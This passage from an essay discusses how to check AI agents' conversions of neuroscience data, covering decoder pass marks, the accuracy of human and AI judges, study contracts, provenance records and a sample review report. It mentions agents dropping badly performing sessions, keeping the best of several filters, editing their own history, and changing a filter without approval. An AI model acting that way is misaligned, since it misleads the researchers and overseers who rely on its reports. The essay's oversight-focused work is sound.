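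A person can compare far more data in a good plot than in a list of values. *Scrub Data* had an agent build an interactive map with a timeline before cleaning 89 million GPS positions of wild animals. A track that jumps across a continent stands out immediately on such a map. For neural recordings, a reviewer can draw the raw and converted signals on the same axes. Under the benchmark's prompt, the agent should plot every processing step, but only for up to two sessions, so a problem such as dropped camera frames may lie in sessions that nobody plotted.

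### Running the analysis

Another check is to run the intended analysis on the data. Zhang and Branson's verifier trains the decoder on 70% of the experimental trials and measures its balanced accuracy on the other 30%. Each output variable has its own pass mark, 4.5 standard deviations below the reference decoder's mean accuracy over 20 random splits.

Suppose the variable is lick side, with three classes, and the 20 runs have a mean accuracy of 0.600 and a standard deviation of 0.004. The pass mark is 0.600 − 4.5 × 0.004 = 0.582, or 97% of the reference's accuracy. A dataset that reaches 0.585 passes, and one that reaches 0.579 fails. This is a typical case, because the median pass mark in the benchmark is 96.8% of the reference's mean. (Zhang and Branson give this median for 54 output variables, while their results list 31, so it may include variables from other versions of the tasks.)

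A 3% margin allows the agent's data to lose about 7% of the reference's gain over guessing, since guessing already gives 0.333 and the reference adds 0.267. The margin also depends on dataset size. In a small dataset, where the standard deviation might be 0.03, the pass mark would drop to 0.465, and the data could lose half of the gain and still pass. The standard deviation is estimated from only 20 runs, so its typical error is about 16%. In the first example, that error moves the pass mark by about 0.003, so results within 0.003 of the pass mark are inconclusive.

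The margin accounts only for random variation in how the data is split. A different but defensible choice of time bins can change accuracy by more than 3%, so a failure is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove there is an error.

Without a reference, a researcher can compare the decoder's accuracy with guessing or with the accuracies in the original paper. The main prompt gives agents the rule that a result below 1.5 times the guessing level may indicate a bug. The expert reference falls below that threshold for eight of its 31 variables. For example, it has 58.7% accuracy in predicting whether the picture changed, where guessing gives 50%. Some variables are hard to decode from the recorded neurons. Shuffling the labels between experimental trials and retraining the decoder is more informative. If accuracy stays the same, the decoder has found no link between the neurons and that variable.

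High decoder accuracy doesn't prove that the data are correct. Coarse time bins and hand-picked neurons can raise it, and so can errors in the data. If the agent cuts a recording into overlapping experimental trials, some moments end up in both the training and the test data. The decoder also receives input variables along with the neural activity, and one of these may reveal the answer. If one input is the time since the last reward, the decoder could learn a trial's outcome without using any neurons. Training it on the inputs alone would expose this. Swapping "left" and "right" throughout the data wouldn't lower accuracy, because the decoder would learn the swapped labels equally well.

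### Reviewing the decisions

Reading the agent's decisions takes a lot of work, but it can reveal errors that don't show up in counts or accuracy figures. Zhang and Branson agreed on 90% of their 1,236 pairs of ratings after reducing each rating to acceptable or not. This overstates how well they agreed on mistakes, because they rated most decisions acceptable. If they had flagged decisions at random, just as often, they would have agreed on 78%, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.55. Between them they flagged 218 decisions as mistakes, but they both flagged only 95 of those.

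They then gave the job to AI judges based on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each judge received the agent's script, its notes, the converted data and the full log of its actions, and rated every decision. In one condition the judges also had the expert's solution and the reasons for it, while in the other they used the paper and its code instead, as a researcher with a new dataset would. In the table, every rater is compared with Zhang, who identified 159 mistakes.

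| Reviewer | Expert solution | Decisions flagged | Mistakes caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branson | yes | 154 | 60% | 62% |
| Opus 4.6 | yes | 333 | 72% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | yes | 469 | 86% | 29% |
| both models agree | yes | 298 | 67% | 36% |
| Opus 4.6 | no | 132 | 28% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 323 | 56% | 28% |

When given the expert's solution, the judges caught more of Zhang's mistakes than Branson did, but about two thirds of their flags were false alarms. They often marked a decision as wrong because it differed superficially from the expert's. Some of these alarms may be justified, since the two humans also disagreed about many mistakes. The judges are still useful for directing a human's attention. Someone who read only the decisions that GPT-5.4 flagged would read 38% of the total and find 86% of the mistakes.

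Without the expert's solution, GPT-5.4 flagged 26% of the decisions and caught 56% of the mistakes, about twice as many as a random selection of that size would contain. Zhang and Branson conclude that such judges are not very useful even as an aid. That seems a little harsh, since a review took about four minutes per trial and did help locate mistakes. But GPT-5.4 missed 44% of the mistakes and Opus 4.6 missed 72%, so neither model's approval is a reason to trust a dataset. Having one company's model judge the other's work didn't help.

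Both judges are now old models. Zhang and Branson also ran Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 as judges on every trial and released the verdicts, but they don't report how well these verdicts agree with the human ratings. Anyone could calculate the agreement for the first round from the released data.

Newer judges in other fields miss less but still make many errors. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra judged 245 runs of agents that had to recover from errors while using a computer. The model and the human judges each passed 29 runs, but only 22 were the same runs, so the humans failed about a quarter of the runs the model passed.

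*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) compared a panel of models, including GPT-5.5, with one of the paper's authors on 500 passages translated from Pali. The panel caught 97.4% of the errors, and 64.5% of its flags were right. However, the test set had an unusually high error rate, 38%. If the panel worked equally well on material with the 13% error rate found in the conversion decisions, only about 30% of its flags would be right. That is no better than the older judges did on neuroscience data, though the panel missed far fewer errors.

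A judge can do well on both counts if experts prepare it for a narrow task. The one in *MBABench* reached a balanced accuracy of 0.88 against 408 expert annotations of finance spreadsheets. Experts had to write precise criteria, build test cases with deliberate errors and label the agents' work. A laboratory that converts many similar datasets could justify that effort, but for a single dataset it would be quicker to have an expert review the conversion directly.

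### What the output can't show

Suppose two laboratories receive identical files of 57 sessions from their agents. One laboratory recorded only those 57, while the other recorded 60 and its agent dropped three in which the decoder performed badly. Any check that reads only the file must give both the same verdict. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) makes this argument for AI-run studies in general. Whether a missing item is a fault depends on what the plan required, and the plan isn't part of the output.

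The proposed remedy is a study contract, a record that a person approves before the work starts and that the agent can't change afterwards. It fixes the question, the data, the groups to compare, the measures, the list of expected runs and the evidence that each claim needs. It also defines which changes the agent may make on its own, so the agent can still adapt. If the contract lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the final record has to account for all 24, because someone who sees only the 20 results might find nothing wrong with them.

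In a small test, Waks and Glocker gave 18 AI judges eight study packages, each with one deliberate fault. When a package contradicted itself, for example because a file didn't match its recorded checksum, between 16 and 18 judges flagged it. When a required results file was missing, one judge flagged it, and when a package didn't state how the data had been divided, two did. The judges mostly abstained when something was missing, as their instructions allowed, and none called a faulty package clean. A simple program found all eight faults, but it had access to the approved plan and a rule written for each fault, so the result doesn't show that programs are better reviewers. Waks and Glocker also wrote all the cases themselves.

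For a data conversion, a one-page plan may be enough. Before the agent starts, the researcher lists the raw sessions, the permitted reasons for leaving one out, and the changes that require approval. Afterwards, every session must be either in the dataset or on a list of exclusions with a reason. This check shows whether the agent followed the plan, but not whether the plan was right, and it can't reveal recordings the laboratory never released.

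A provenance record adds the history of each change. In *Scrub Data*, the agent can change the data only by submitting a script. A server runs the script and saves the result as a new version, leaving all earlier versions untouched. A reviewer can rebuild any version from the raw data and count what each step removed. The wildlife project went from 89 million positions to about 2.5 million, so it's very important to know which step dropped which animals, and why.

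Failed attempts belong in the record as well. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents produce training data for robots, and it keeps a ledger of every attempt, including the rejected ones. If an agent tried five filters and kept the one with the best decoder accuracy, only such a ledger or the full log of its actions would show the other four. The system also labels each physical quantity as measured, fitted, assumed or unknown, and these labels would also suit the metadata of a converted dataset. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler arrangement that keeps a project's tasks and comments in plain text files, so that a reader can compare an agent's claims with the files on disk.

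All these records show only what the agent did, so a variable can be wrong even if a server logged it accurately. Their reliability also depends on preventing the agent from editing them, because an agent that can edit its own history can accidentally leave things out of it as easily as out of a dataset.

### How much to leave to programs

One argument for more automation is the amount of work involved in checking. Kubota and colleagues warn that if AI reduces the effort of producing papers faster than the effort of checking them, claims will accumulate faster than researchers can evaluate them. Checking also brings little professional reward, so people tend not to do it. A program can apply the same test to hundreds of datasets without skipping any. The AI judges let Zhang and Branson compare prompts, models and agent programs across hundreds of trials, which they could hardly have rated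 by hand.

Automatic checks can replace human ones where a program has access to the true values. In Zhang and colleagues' robot project, a simulator records the exact position of every object, and separate checks compare each generated video with that record. Robots trained only on this data succeeded in 93 of 100 attempts, compared with 84 for robots trained on the same number of demonstrations by human operators. An old neuroscience dataset has no such record, and its true labels exist only in the raw files, the documentation and the memory of the people who ran the experiment.

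The main argument for expert review is that an agent can misread a field and then repeat the mistake in its conversion, its sanity checks and its review of another agent's work. Kubota and colleagues cite an experiment by Brodeur and others in which AI-led teams were substantially worse than other teams at finding coding and data errors, especially when the code rested on a flawed idea. Such errors can have serious consequences. Kubota and colleagues also describe how Baggerly and Coombes reconstructed the analysis behind gene-expression tests intended to guide cancer treatment and found misaligned samples and mislabelled data.

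Expert time is scarce. Zhang and Branson's benchmark covers only eight datasets because each needed a written reference solution. It makes sense to run every count, relation and spot check automatically on each new version, and to save the expert for questions of meaning: which raw variable the agent used, what it left out, and how it aligned the signals. These questions are a minority of the decisions in a conversion, and an expert who knows the experiment can often settle one in minutes.

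### A report for one dataset

A short report lets later users see what a reviewer has and hasn't established. The example below is for an invented dataset with no expert reference, in which twelve mice turned a wheel to choose left or right. The dataset has 60 recorded sessions.

| Check | Test | Result | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and layout | verifier on the final files; second run of the script on two sessions | pass; identical arrays | whether the script reads the right variables |
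| Mice and sessions | comparison with the list of raw recordings | 12 of 12 mice, 57 of 60 sessions; the log explains two exclusions | why session 41 is missing |
| Neurons | comparison with the paper | 9,610, against 7,900 in the paper, which applies a stricter quality criterion | whether the additional neurons are reliable |
| Choice labels | reward only after a choice on the stimulus side; video of five choices | no exceptions; all five agree | nothing specific |
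| Timing | delay between wheel speed and motion energy at the start and end of each session | no delay in 55 sessions, three bins at the end of sessions 12 and 30 | the cause |
| Spot checks | 30 random values, fetched from the raw files by separate code | all match | faults in fewer than about 10% of values |
| Decoder | prediction of choice, with real and shuffled labels | 71% and 50% balanced accuracy | how much a better conversion would achieve |
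| Decisions | expert review of nine decisions; AI judge without a reference on the other 17 | expert: eight acceptable, one concerning; judge: four flags, of which the expert upheld one | mistakes among the 13 decisions that only the judge has read |
| Completeness | comparison of the agent's log with the plan | one filter changed without approval, then restored | recordings that the laboratory didn't release |

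Without sessions 12 and 30, the dataset is suitable for analyses of choice. It isn't suitable for comparing sessions over time until someone explains why session 41 is missing.
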